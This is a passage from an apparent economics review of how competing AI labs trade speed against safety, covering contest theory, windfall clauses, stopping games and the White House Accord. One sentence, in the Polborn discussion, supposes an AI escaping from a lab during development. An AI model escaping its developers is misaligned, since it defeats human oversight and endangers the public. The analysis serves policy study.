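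Unequal information reduces effort even more in an all-pay auction. In the same example, average total effort falls from 100 to 60, according to a formula that Einy and colleagues reproduce. The informed lab also loses less often in this kind of contest, since *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) shows that the two players win equally often.

With more than two labs, some of these patterns disappear. Einy and colleagues describe a contest with one informed and seven uninformed players, in which the informed player wins slightly more often than each of the others. In *Multi-player contests with asymmetric information*, Wärneryd (2012) finds that if the prize might be worth nothing, all the uninformed players drop out when there are enough informed ones.

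### Waiting to learn what the prize is worth

Labs that don't know the prize's value could wait for more information before investing. When a company can postpone an investment but not undo it, waiting is worthwhile if the company may learn something important in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of waiting the option value of delay. But a lab that waits may lose the prize to a rival that invests sooner.

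*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two risk-neutral firms that can each pay a fixed sum to start a research project. Once started, a project succeeds at a random time. Everyone can see the prize's current value, which changes unpredictably, and the first firm to succeed receives the whole prize at its value on that day.

Suppose a project costs 10 and takes four years on average to succeed. The interest rate is 5%, and the prize's value is as likely to grow as to shrink in a way that leaves its expected growth at zero. Weeds's formulas give the value the prize must reach before a lab starts:

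| | Value varies by about 22% a year | Value varies by about 57% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A lone lab would break even | 12 | 12 |
| A lone lab would start | 24 | 60 |
| First lab starts, if each fears being beaten | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| Second lab starts, after the first | 29.3 | 45.0 |
| Both start together, if each trusts the other to wait | Not an equilibrium | 110 |

A lone lab waits until the prize is worth well above the break-even value, and waits longer when that value is more volatile. Competition can remove most of this delay. In the first column, a lab that planned to wait until 24 would expect its rival to start at 23, so it would prefer to start a little before that, as would the rival in its place. The planned starting value keeps falling until going first is no better than following, which happens at 12.6.

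When the prize's value is more volatile, both labs could instead wait until the prize is worth 110, almost twice the value at which a lone lab would start. If one lab invests, the other has to respond sooner or risk losing the prize. Starting early therefore brings only a short lead and starts a race that both would rather postpone. Weeds compares this to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

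The early race is still a second equilibrium in this case, and Weeds considers the long wait more reasonable because both firms prefer it. The version published in 2002 reports the same two patterns, a race to pre-empt and a mutual delay. But the long wait requires each lab to believe the other will hold back, and a lab that wrongly trusts its rival could lose most of its chance of the prize.

A merger could make the first project start earlier or later. If one company owned both projects in the volatile example, it would start the first at 62 and the second at about 270. The first project would start later than in the race to pre-empt, but earlier than if two rivals were waiting for each other.

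### What is uncertain about the AI prize

Profits are uncertain even for the lab with the best model, because cheaper rivals may soon match it. Regulation could limit what a lab may sell, or protect the leader by making entry expensive for others. The length of a lead matters too, and nobody knows whether leads will stay as short as they have been. (A catastrophe could also destroy the prize, which raises different questions because the labs' own speed affects the chance of it.)

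Owning shares in several labs protects investors against one lab losing, but not against AI as a whole being less profitable than they hoped. For an investor who owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the race resembles a shared prize of uncertain value, and the covariance term gives a reason for caution even if the investor doesn't care who wins. The discount should be small for someone with little of their wealth in AI, and large for someone whose other investments would also collapse if AI profits were disappointing.

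The prize for AGI may be more like the jackpot of 400 than a prize of 50 or 150. A cautious lab that expected to share that jackpot would give it a weight of less than 1%, although it accounts for 80% of the prize's average value. Arguments about whether AGI would be worth $10 trillion or $50 trillion should then have little effect on such a lab's effort. The profits it could expect if AGI turned out to be worth less than hoped would matter much more.

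Weeds's model may help explain why labs might still spend heavily before these questions are answered. If a lab waits for regulators to decide, or for customers to show what they will pay, its rivals might buy the chips and hire the researchers first. But real labs can invest in stages and learn from selling each model, so their choice is less stark than it is for firms that must commit everything at once.

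### Whether optimists set the pace

Labs may disagree about what the prize is worth without any of them having better information. Suppose two risk-neutral labs compete in a winner-take-all lottery contest. One believes the prize is worth 150, the other believes it is worth 50, and each knows what the other thinks. The optimist spends 28.1 and the pessimist 9.4. Their total of 37.5 is less than the 50 they would spend if both believed the prize was worth 100. The optimist wins three times in four, but it doesn't need to spend much because its rival spends so little.

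But if a second optimist joins, also valuing the prize at 150, the two optimists spend 37.5 each and the pessimist drops out. Total effort is 75, compared with 66.7 for three labs that all value the prize at 100. Optimists therefore determine total effort when there are at least two of them. If the prize turns out to be worth only 50, each optimist has spent 37.5 to win an average of 25.

Several AI labs may be optimistic enough for this to apply, though heavy spending alone doesn't prove it. Fundraising may add to the optimism. A lab that sells shares gets the best price from the investors who value it most, so its budget may reflect their hopes more than the average investor's view.

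## When speed endangers every lab

AGI would be worth nothing to the labs if it caused a disaster that ruined all of them, and their own speed makes such a disaster more likely.

Suppose each of three labs would lose 100 in a disaster, and one lab can speed up in a way that raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This adds 3 to the labs' combined expected loss, but the lab that speeds up bears only 1 of it. If speeding up also raises its chance of winning a prize of 100 from 33% to 35%, its expected gain of 2 exceeds its expected loss, so it will go ahead. The labs as a group gain nothing, because the extra chance of winning comes from the other two. People outside the labs would suffer too, but their losses don't enter the calculation.

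A lab has even less reason to hold back if it expects a rival to create the same danger anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this argument to a race like the one Weeds studied, in which competitors choose when to invest. If a disaster is equally likely and equally bad whether a lab leads or follows, the lab's choice between the two depends only on the gap between first and second place. If the lab's own work adds to the danger, part of the risk still affects that choice.

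### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each lab has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The lab with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The probability of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level, so the other labs' precautions make no difference.

In a disaster every lab gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call the enmity between the labs. At e = 1 the contest is winner-take-all, and a lab is as badly off when a rival wins as it is in a disaster. At e = 0.5 losing is worth half as much as winning.

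In one example, two labs know each other's capabilities, 1.2 and 1, and e = 0.5. If the stronger lab chose a safety of 0.6, its score would be 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. The weaker lab could beat that with a safety just under 0.4. Its average payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lost, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the stronger lab has to cut its own safety.

The stronger lab can stop cutting safety at 0.4, where its score is 0.8. To match that score, the weaker lab would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it on average. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the weaker lab no longer gains by overtaking. The stronger lab wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

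Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the general solution for labs that know each other's capabilities:

winner's safety = lead / e

where the lead is the difference in capability between the best two labs. If this comes to more than 1, the winner is completely safe. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when the winner takes everything and 60% when losing is worth half as much as winning. It falls to zero when losing is worth 80% as much.

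More labs make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and e is 0.5, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 23% with two labs and 45% with five.

### Giving away part of the winnings

Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner's money goes to good causes. If the labs care about those causes, the donation narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the winner and the losers both get some satisfaction from it.

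Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d the fraction of its value that money loses, in the labs' eyes, when it goes to the causes instead of to the winner. The clause reduces e to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − d × t)

In the two-lab example, let d be 0.3. If the winner must give away half of the prize, e falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. Giving away 68% reduces e to 0.2, which makes the winner completely safe. The winner's average payoff then rises from 0.4 to about 0.80 and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.64, so both labs would want the clause. They give up part of the prize but no longer face a 60% chance of losing all of it.

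The clause fails if the labs think the causes are worthless. With d = 1, a donation shrinks the winner's and loser's payoffs in the same proportion, so e stays at 0.5 and the danger doesn't change. In the two-lab example, the stronger lab would accept a clause that guaranteed safety as long as d was no more than about 0.71.

Labs could also sign before anyone knows who will be ahead. They would then have to pledge the whole prize to be sure of full safety. With e at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, two labs would agree to this if d was at most about 0.42, and five labs if it was at most about 0.67. Five labs would accept worse terms because their race is more dangerous without a clause.

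Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no lab can leave the sacrifice to others. They recognise that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. The model also takes each lab's capability as given. Liu and Treich showed that sharing the gains can make risk-averse labs spend more on getting ahead, but labs in this model can't do this. The model may therefore overstate how much sharing would reduce the danger.

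### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a lab's chance of building AGI first. Putting them into safety makes a disaster less likely once AGI arrives, but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more labs, the labs put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

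They find that the labs' expected payoff from AGI is positive until the number of labs passes a critical level, after which it is negative but the labs race anyway. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a lab whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger changes direction at the critical number. A small example, which does not come from their paper, shows how this can happen. The first lab to build AGI gets 100 and the others get nothing, unless there is a disaster, which costs every lab 100. The chance of disaster is the square of the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that spent 40% on speed brings a 16% chance. The labs discount the future at 20% a year.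 A lab that spent everything on speed would take 25 years to succeed on average, or 2.5 years with ten times the budget. In equilibrium:

| Number of labs | Chance of disaster, small budgets | Chance of disaster, ten times the budget | Average payoff per lab when AGI arrives, small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.1% | 13.7% | 26 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 10 | 17.4% | 18.2% | −9 |

The critical number of labs here is five. With two labs, AGI is worth having on average, so the labs lose out by waiting and they hurry. Larger budgets shorten the wait, which lets the labs put a larger share of their budgets into safety. With ten labs, AGI is worse than nothing on average, so each lab benefits from delay and has some reason to go slowly. Larger budgets weaken this reason, because AGI will arrive soon whatever any one lab does.

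The changes in the table are small, and a different rule for disasters would produce different ones, but their direction matters for policy. If only a few labs are racing, a limit on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. According to a UChicago Harris article, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have room for both safety and new capability. The article also reports that a lab that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that labs may support regulation because common limits would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why some AI leaders ask for rules while investing billions in the race.

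*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches a different conclusion about the number of labs. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, and the least restricted technology determines the chance of disaster. A player more careful than its rivals therefore loses ground without making anybody safer. In equilibrium all players choose the same restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how loose they are.

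Polborn finds that recklessness is greatest with two competitors, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the result when there are many. His formula supports this when winning matters little compared with surviving. But if the competitor keenest to win would gain more from winning instead of losing than it would lose in a disaster, three competitors are under more pressure to be reckless than two.

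The two kinds of model differ on whose precautions matter. In the example with ten labs, only the winner's precautions matter, so each lab's have a one in ten chance of making a difference. In Polborn's model, any player that makes its restrictions looser than everyone else's is certain to raise the danger, however many players there are. His model may suit an AI that could escape from any lab during development, while the ten-lab model suits a danger that begins with the first AGI.

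### Separating the contest from the shared danger

A lab may race because it wants the prize, or because other labs would bear most of the danger it adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. AI helps with AI research during this period, so progress accelerates.

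Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time before the most powerful models arrive, but it also means more months with models that are already dangerous. In the main example the first effect is larger, so delay makes a disaster less likely.

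Each of the three labs keeps a business worth some amount B if it survives, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start makes a lab's odds against a rival 2.5 times as high. A disaster at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab and maximises their combined payoff. He also removes each cause of racing separately:

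| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months in the second row come from applying his formula to the 3.1% research share.

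Gan explains these speeds by asking how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger by adding up the monthly rates at which a disaster could occur. Under the common rule, a month of delay must remove 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the requirement triples to 0.75 points. The prize raises it by another 7.5, to about 8.3 points. Racing labs therefore reject many delays that would benefit all three.

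Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points between the race and the common rule, or 91%. But if each lab must first count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then explains only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

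Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of disaster in the race. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap, but averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44%, slightly less than the shared danger.

These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. He also assumes the size of the prize. He then chooses the contest's sensitivity, meaning how much a head start improves a lab's odds, so that labs in the model spend that 50%. This attributes to the contest any speed that impatience and the shared danger don't explain. The model doesn't show that real labs would finish in 18 months or that a head start would help them this much.

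No sensitivity fits when a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12% chance of disaster. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of disaster at 5% to 10%, which is below that limit. He argues that the chance should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than it is overall, but someone who accepted the survey figures even for a fast takeoff couldn't use his main calculation.

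The common rule's 69 months also depend partly on a payoff that gives little reason to hurry, because it leaves out what the labs earn from customers during takeoff and what the public gains from better AI. If the rule could delay takeoff by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of disaster would be 47%.

Dividing the gains more evenly slows the race in this model. In the main example, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. If it made up a quarter, with the sensitivity unchanged, the labs would spend 8.4% on capability research and the chance of disaster would be 49%. The labs are risk-neutral, and the rest of the value doesn't depend on who arrives first, so it resembles the guaranteed payments that reduced effort in the earlier contests.

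Having more labs can also make disaster more likely. Two labs spend 11% on capability research, with a 53% chance of disaster, while four spend the maximum of 95%, with an 81% chance. Gan assumes here that adding labs doesn't raise the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

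Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk of disaster much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. The rivals in Gan's model can't respond to events during the race. Labs that could see each other stop might restrain themselves more, a possibility Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied.

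Publishing every advance immediately would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule. No lab could get ahead of the others, and each lab's research would speed up all of them, so each would take the whole danger into account. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases are delayed, leave some research secret and reach foreign rivals. The result therefore doesn't show that today's open-weight releases slow the race.

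### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026 the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to bring in an independent auditor and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

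Gan concludes that the audits will not slow the race, because a lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. They could still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety work. Suppose every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, and responded by raising its capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't increase their capability research. If they kept the 25% safety share and followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

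The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. A law would remove the objection that the accord is voluntary. Gan replies that a law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

A defender of the accord could reasonably answer that cutting the chance of disaster by 21 percentage points would be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits work. An auditor who stopped a lab from using a dangerous model could prevent a disaster, and might slow that lab as well. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. A common rule on speed also has problems, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, and any lab would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

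### Caution when every choice is a gamble

None of these papers examines how aversion to financial risk changes the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that labs maximise their expected payoff, and Bova and colleagues keep this assumption. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also reason from expected payoffs. Gan assumes that labs are risk-neutral, though he mentions Skaperdas and Gan's finding that the effect of risk attitudes depends on liability.

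Polborn comes closest to including attitudes to risk. He gives each player a number for how much extra chance of disaster it would accept for a better chance of winning. This allows for any degree of caution but doesn't explain where the caution comes from. His historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who learned that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that destroyed the world. At first, Compton thought even a Nazi victory would be better than taking that chance, which corresponds to a number of zero in the model. Compton later accepted odds of up to about three in a million.

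The calculations below apply the risk aversion from earlier sections to these models and are not published results.

A lab that holds back still faces danger from its rivals, so racing and holding back are both gambles. Suppose a rival will race whatever the lab does. If the lab races too, there is a 40% chance of disaster, a 30% chance that it comes first and a 30% chance that it comes second. If it holds back, there is a 30% chance of disaster and a 70% chance that it comes second. First place is worth 100, second place 50 and a disaster nothing.

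A risk-neutral lab races because racing is worth 45 on average and holding back is worth 35. With constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.02, racing is worth as much to the lab as a guaranteed 30, and holding back as much as a guaranteed 29, so it barely prefers to race. At r = 0.05, the values are 17 and 21, so it holds back. But if second place were worth only 10, even the lab with r = 0.05 would race, because holding back would protect it from a disaster but leave it with very little.

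The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same pattern. For a risk-averse lab, the step from ruin to second place adds more utility than an equal step from second place to first. This reduces e, the enmity, if second place is worth something. With a lead of 0.2 and a first prize of 100, the chance of avoiding a disaster is:

| Second place is worth | Risk-neutral labs | Labs with r = 0.02 |
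|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 27% | 37% |
| 50 | 40% | 74% |
| 75 | 80% | 100% |

If the winner takes everything, risk aversion makes no difference, because losing is as bad as a disaster. A valuable second place makes all the labs safer, but in the middle rows the effect is much larger for risk-averse labs. With two labs, only the weaker one's caution matters. The stronger lab cuts its safety just enough to make overtaking unattractive to the weaker lab, so a bold rival can force it to take risks even if it is very cautious.

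In Gan's main example, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. If the labs valued wealth by its square root, the winner would have only twice each loser's utility. This has the same effect as reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, so by Gan's figures the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 49%, provided the contest's sensitivity stayed the same. If we instead fitted the sensitivity so that risk-averse labs also spend 50% on capability research, it would double and the chance of disaster would stay at 75%. We therefore can't use the model to tell whether risk aversion is already slowing real labs.

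In these calculations, sharing the gains and being risk-averse both favour safety, but sharing could still increase effort, as it often did in the contests without a shared danger. A self-funded lab that no longer fears ruin might spend more on capability research without cutting its precautions. The effect on the risk of disaster would depend on how much danger the extra research added.

Caution about money may also do little to restrain the people in charge. Founders who have sold most of their shares can lose their fortune if a rival wins, so losing may be almost as bad for them financially as a disaster. Shareholders lose no more money on their shares in a disaster than in a bankruptcy. The difference is that a disaster also harms people, including the founders, and a utility function for wealth can't measure how much anyone fears that harm.

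People could also disagree about whether holding back is the cautious choice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, who will eventually die without new medicine. He finds that high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting, even with concave utility for years of healthy life. He is asking when superintelligence should arrive, not how labs behave when they compete, so his result doesn't justify racing. But a founder who shared his view could be very risk-averse and still think delay was the greater risk.

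## Seeing a rival's strength, and seeing a rival stop

A lab may know how good its rival's technology is but not whether the rival is still developing it, or know that the rival has halted its training runs but not what the last one produced. Openness about capability can make a dangerous race better or worse, depending on how close the labs are. Openness about stopping usually helps, though it can tempt each lab to wait for the other to stop first.

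### When labs know each other's capabilities

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs get ahead by skimping on safety, and the race can be more dangerous when labs know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that this result holds when enmity is high and the best performer is certain to win. They add luck to the model and find that knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when small leads decide it. They write about states racing for a military technology, but their model works equally well for labs.

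Start with the race without luck. Suppose that two labs' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and that losing is worth half as much as winning. A lab that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of two-thirds of that capability, up to a maximum of 1. If capabilities are public, the winner's safety is twice its lead, again up to 1. For a leader with a capability of 1, the chance of disaster is:

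| Rival's capability | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs of labs | 19% | 23% |

When labs' capabilities are secret, the leader can't tell whether its rival is level or far behind, so it takes the same precautions whatever the gap. When capabilities are public, a leader with a comfortable margin can take more precautions, but two labs that find they are level cut theirs to zero.

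Making capabilities public therefore produces both more completely safe races and more very dangerous ones. In this example, 56% of races are completely safe when capabilities are public, compared with 44% when they are secret. But the chance of disaster exceeds two-thirds in 16% of public races and only 6% of secret ones. A public race becomes that dangerous whenever the labs are close in capability, even if both are strong, while a secret race becomes that dangerous only if both labs are weak.

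Luck makes cutting safety less worthwhile, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. In the model, two labs that know they are equal keep a safety level of 0.4, instead of dropping to zero, if a lead of 0.1 would give either one a 73% chance of winning. If the same lead would give only a 60% chance, they are completely safe.

As luck matters more to who wins, safety improves faster in public races than in secret ones. Close rivals who can see each other end up with almost equal performance, so a little luck greatly reduces what either gains by cutting safety further. In secret races, the winner is usually further ahead, so a little luck reduces that gain less. In a high-enmity simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public and secret races were equally dangerous when a lead of 0.1 gave about a 65% chance of winning. With more luck than that, public races were safer.

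They also consider labs that don't know even their own capability, and find this at least as safe as when each lab knows only its own. In the example above, both labs would then be completely safe, since neither would have reason to think it was weak. This could describe the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows whether more resources will bring progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of a large missile arsenal without showing it, and American officials believed they were far behind. The United States built missiles quickly rather than giving up. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik satellite, launched in 1957, was by contrast a real and public achievement by a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases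 fit the model, but they mostly show how fast each side worked, not how much safety it gave up.

The model also holds capability fixed, so it leaves out any effect of openness on how hard labs work to improve. On Kaggle, a visible leaderboard led teams to submit more.

Public tests suggest that the leading AI labs are close in capability, and knowing a rival's capability does the most harm when competitors are close. Whether it does harm here depends on how much a small lead is worth. A small lead may be worth little in the commercial race but a great deal in a race to AGI.

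### Why a visible stop can end the race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two labs that advance at the same steady speed until they choose to stop. A lab that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from what it has built. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Until both labs have stopped, a disaster could end both labs' profits for good. The likelihood of a disaster depends on the more advanced lab's technology.

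A lab whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from advancing exceeds the disaster rate. For example, if another month of work would raise all its future profits by 2%, the lab should go on if the chance of losing them is 1%, but stop if it is 3%. The lab's impatience doesn't matter here, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

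Suppose that advancing raises a lab's profits at a rate of 30% a year, and that the disaster rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. The disaster rate reaches 30% after about 2.6 years. Until then, a lab would continue even if its rival stopped, but afterwards it would stop if its rival did.

If each lab can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point. The proof works backwards:

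1. If one lab has already stopped, the other is alone. Going on no longer pays, so it stops too.
2. If both are still advancing, either lab knows that its own stop would put the other in the position described in step 1. By stopping, it can therefore end the race immediately.
3. If it went on instead, the best it could hope for would be a rival that stood still. Even then, the extra profit wouldn't justify the danger, so it stops.

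The argument also applies to more than two labs, since each lab that stops leaves one fewer in the race, until the last one stops too.

A race that stops can still be very dangerous. In the example, the chance of a disaster during those 2.6 years is 30%. If each lab's advance also reduces its rival's profits at a rate of 10% a year, advancing together raises their profits by only 20% a year. Both labs would then do better by agreeing to stop after two years, when the disaster rate reaches 20%. The agreement would cut the chance of disaster to 19%. Seeing each other stop doesn't make the labs stop this early, because before 2.6 years a lab whose rival stopped would keep going.

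Labs can stop later when their market shares depend more on who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the labs divide a market according to their technology, and the market's value to a lab grows as its technology improves. Suppose that value grows by 30% a year. If the labs split the market equally whatever they do, they stop after 2.6 years, as before. If a one-year lead brings 73% of the market, they could continue for up to four years, by which time the chance of a disaster would be 66%. Making market shares less sensitive to who is ahead would therefore make the latest possible stop earlier.

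The labs in this model are risk-neutral. A simple change to the rule suggests that risk-averse labs would stop sooner. If a lab valued each year's profit by its square root, 30% growth in profit would be only 15% growth in utility, but the lab would still lose everything in a disaster. In the first example, it would stop after 1.6 years instead of 2.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 30% to 13%. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes that the lab bears its own losses.

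### When a stop takes time to notice

Outsiders may not notice for months that a lab has stopped training larger models. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before a rival gets proof of the stop. A lab can then infer very little from silence, because its rival could be advancing or could have stopped last week.

The delay puts the lab that stops first at a disadvantage. Its technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough, the lab does better to keep racing. When both labs reason this way, neither stops, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

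How long a delay this requires depends on the stakes. Suppose the labs have reached a point where the disaster rate is 35% a year and stays there. As before, a lab's profits rise by 30% a year when it advances and fall by 10% a year when its rival does. The labs discount the future at 30% a year. From the paper's formulas, racing until disaster can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

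(disaster rate − gain from own advance + loss from rival's advance) / (discount rate × gain from own advance)

or (0.35 − 0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.3), which is about 20 months. With the rates that Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration, read as yearly rates, the delay would have to be 15 years. Their labs are more patient, discounting the future at only 10% a year, and face a disaster rate of 100% a year, so they have much more to gain from ending the race.

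Even with longer delays, both labs stop in some equilibria. With shorter delays in this example, they stop in every equilibrium, though not necessarily straight away. Each would rather stop second, because it can then advance a little further while its rival stands still, so both may hold out for a while. The faster they can detect a stop, the less they gain from holding out and the sooner they stop.

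### Why faster detection can first make things worse

So far, each lab has been sure that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. In this model, trust is a lab's belief that its rival is not this type.

There are then two ways to end the race. The labs could both stop on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. If the average delay is 17 months and the other figures are as above, trust falls into three zones:

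- Below 85%, neither way works. In every equilibrium, both labs race until there is a disaster.
- Between 85% and 92%, an agreed stop works, but neither lab would stop first. Stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria.
- Above 92%, a lab would stop first if it expected its rival to race until it saw a stop. Two sensible labs may still fail to stop, but the chance of this has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises.

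Faster detection does not help at every level of trust, because it also makes it less dangerous for a lab to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for that proof means years of extra danger if detection is slow, but if detection takes only months, the danger is brief and the lab gets some extra profit while avoiding the risk of stopping alone.

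The next table shows what each choice is worth to a lab with 75% trust in its rival, in years of the lab's current profit. The values for the first two choices assume that a sensible rival keeps to the agreed date, while those for the last two assume that it races until it learns of a stop.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
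| 8 years | 2.83 | 2.79 | 1.55 | 2.22 |
| 2 years | 2.83 | 2.91 | 1.93 | 2.22 |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.42 | 2.22 |

With a delay of eight years, keeping to the agreement is slightly better than waiting for proof. With a delay of two years, waiting is better, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the labs race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below 11 months. At six months, the chance that two sensible labs never stop is at most 27%.

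The same reversal occurs with the paper's own rates when trust is only about 8%, so the level of trust required could be almost anything. Some trust is needed however fast detection is. In this example, a lab with less than 44% trust wouldn't stop first even if its rival would know immediately that it had stopped.

These results also assume that stopping is permanent and makes the technology safe. A real lab can restart a training run. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on how far the race can go then no longer holds, because labs might keep racing under the threat that rivals will resume. The same threat could also lead labs to stop earlier, with each holding back as long as the other does.

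The rule for stopping also changes if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. The lab faces the current danger whatever it does, so it considers only how much more danger the next step would add. A severe but constant danger wouldn't stop the race. Higher background danger could even prolong it, because the labs would have less of a future to protect.

### How people play a race they can see

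In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

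The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players saw each other's past choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average. If both always chose Unsafe, each would earn about 61 points in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

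Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with the lowest risk and 56% in each of the others. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. Participants' earlier choices between gambles also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

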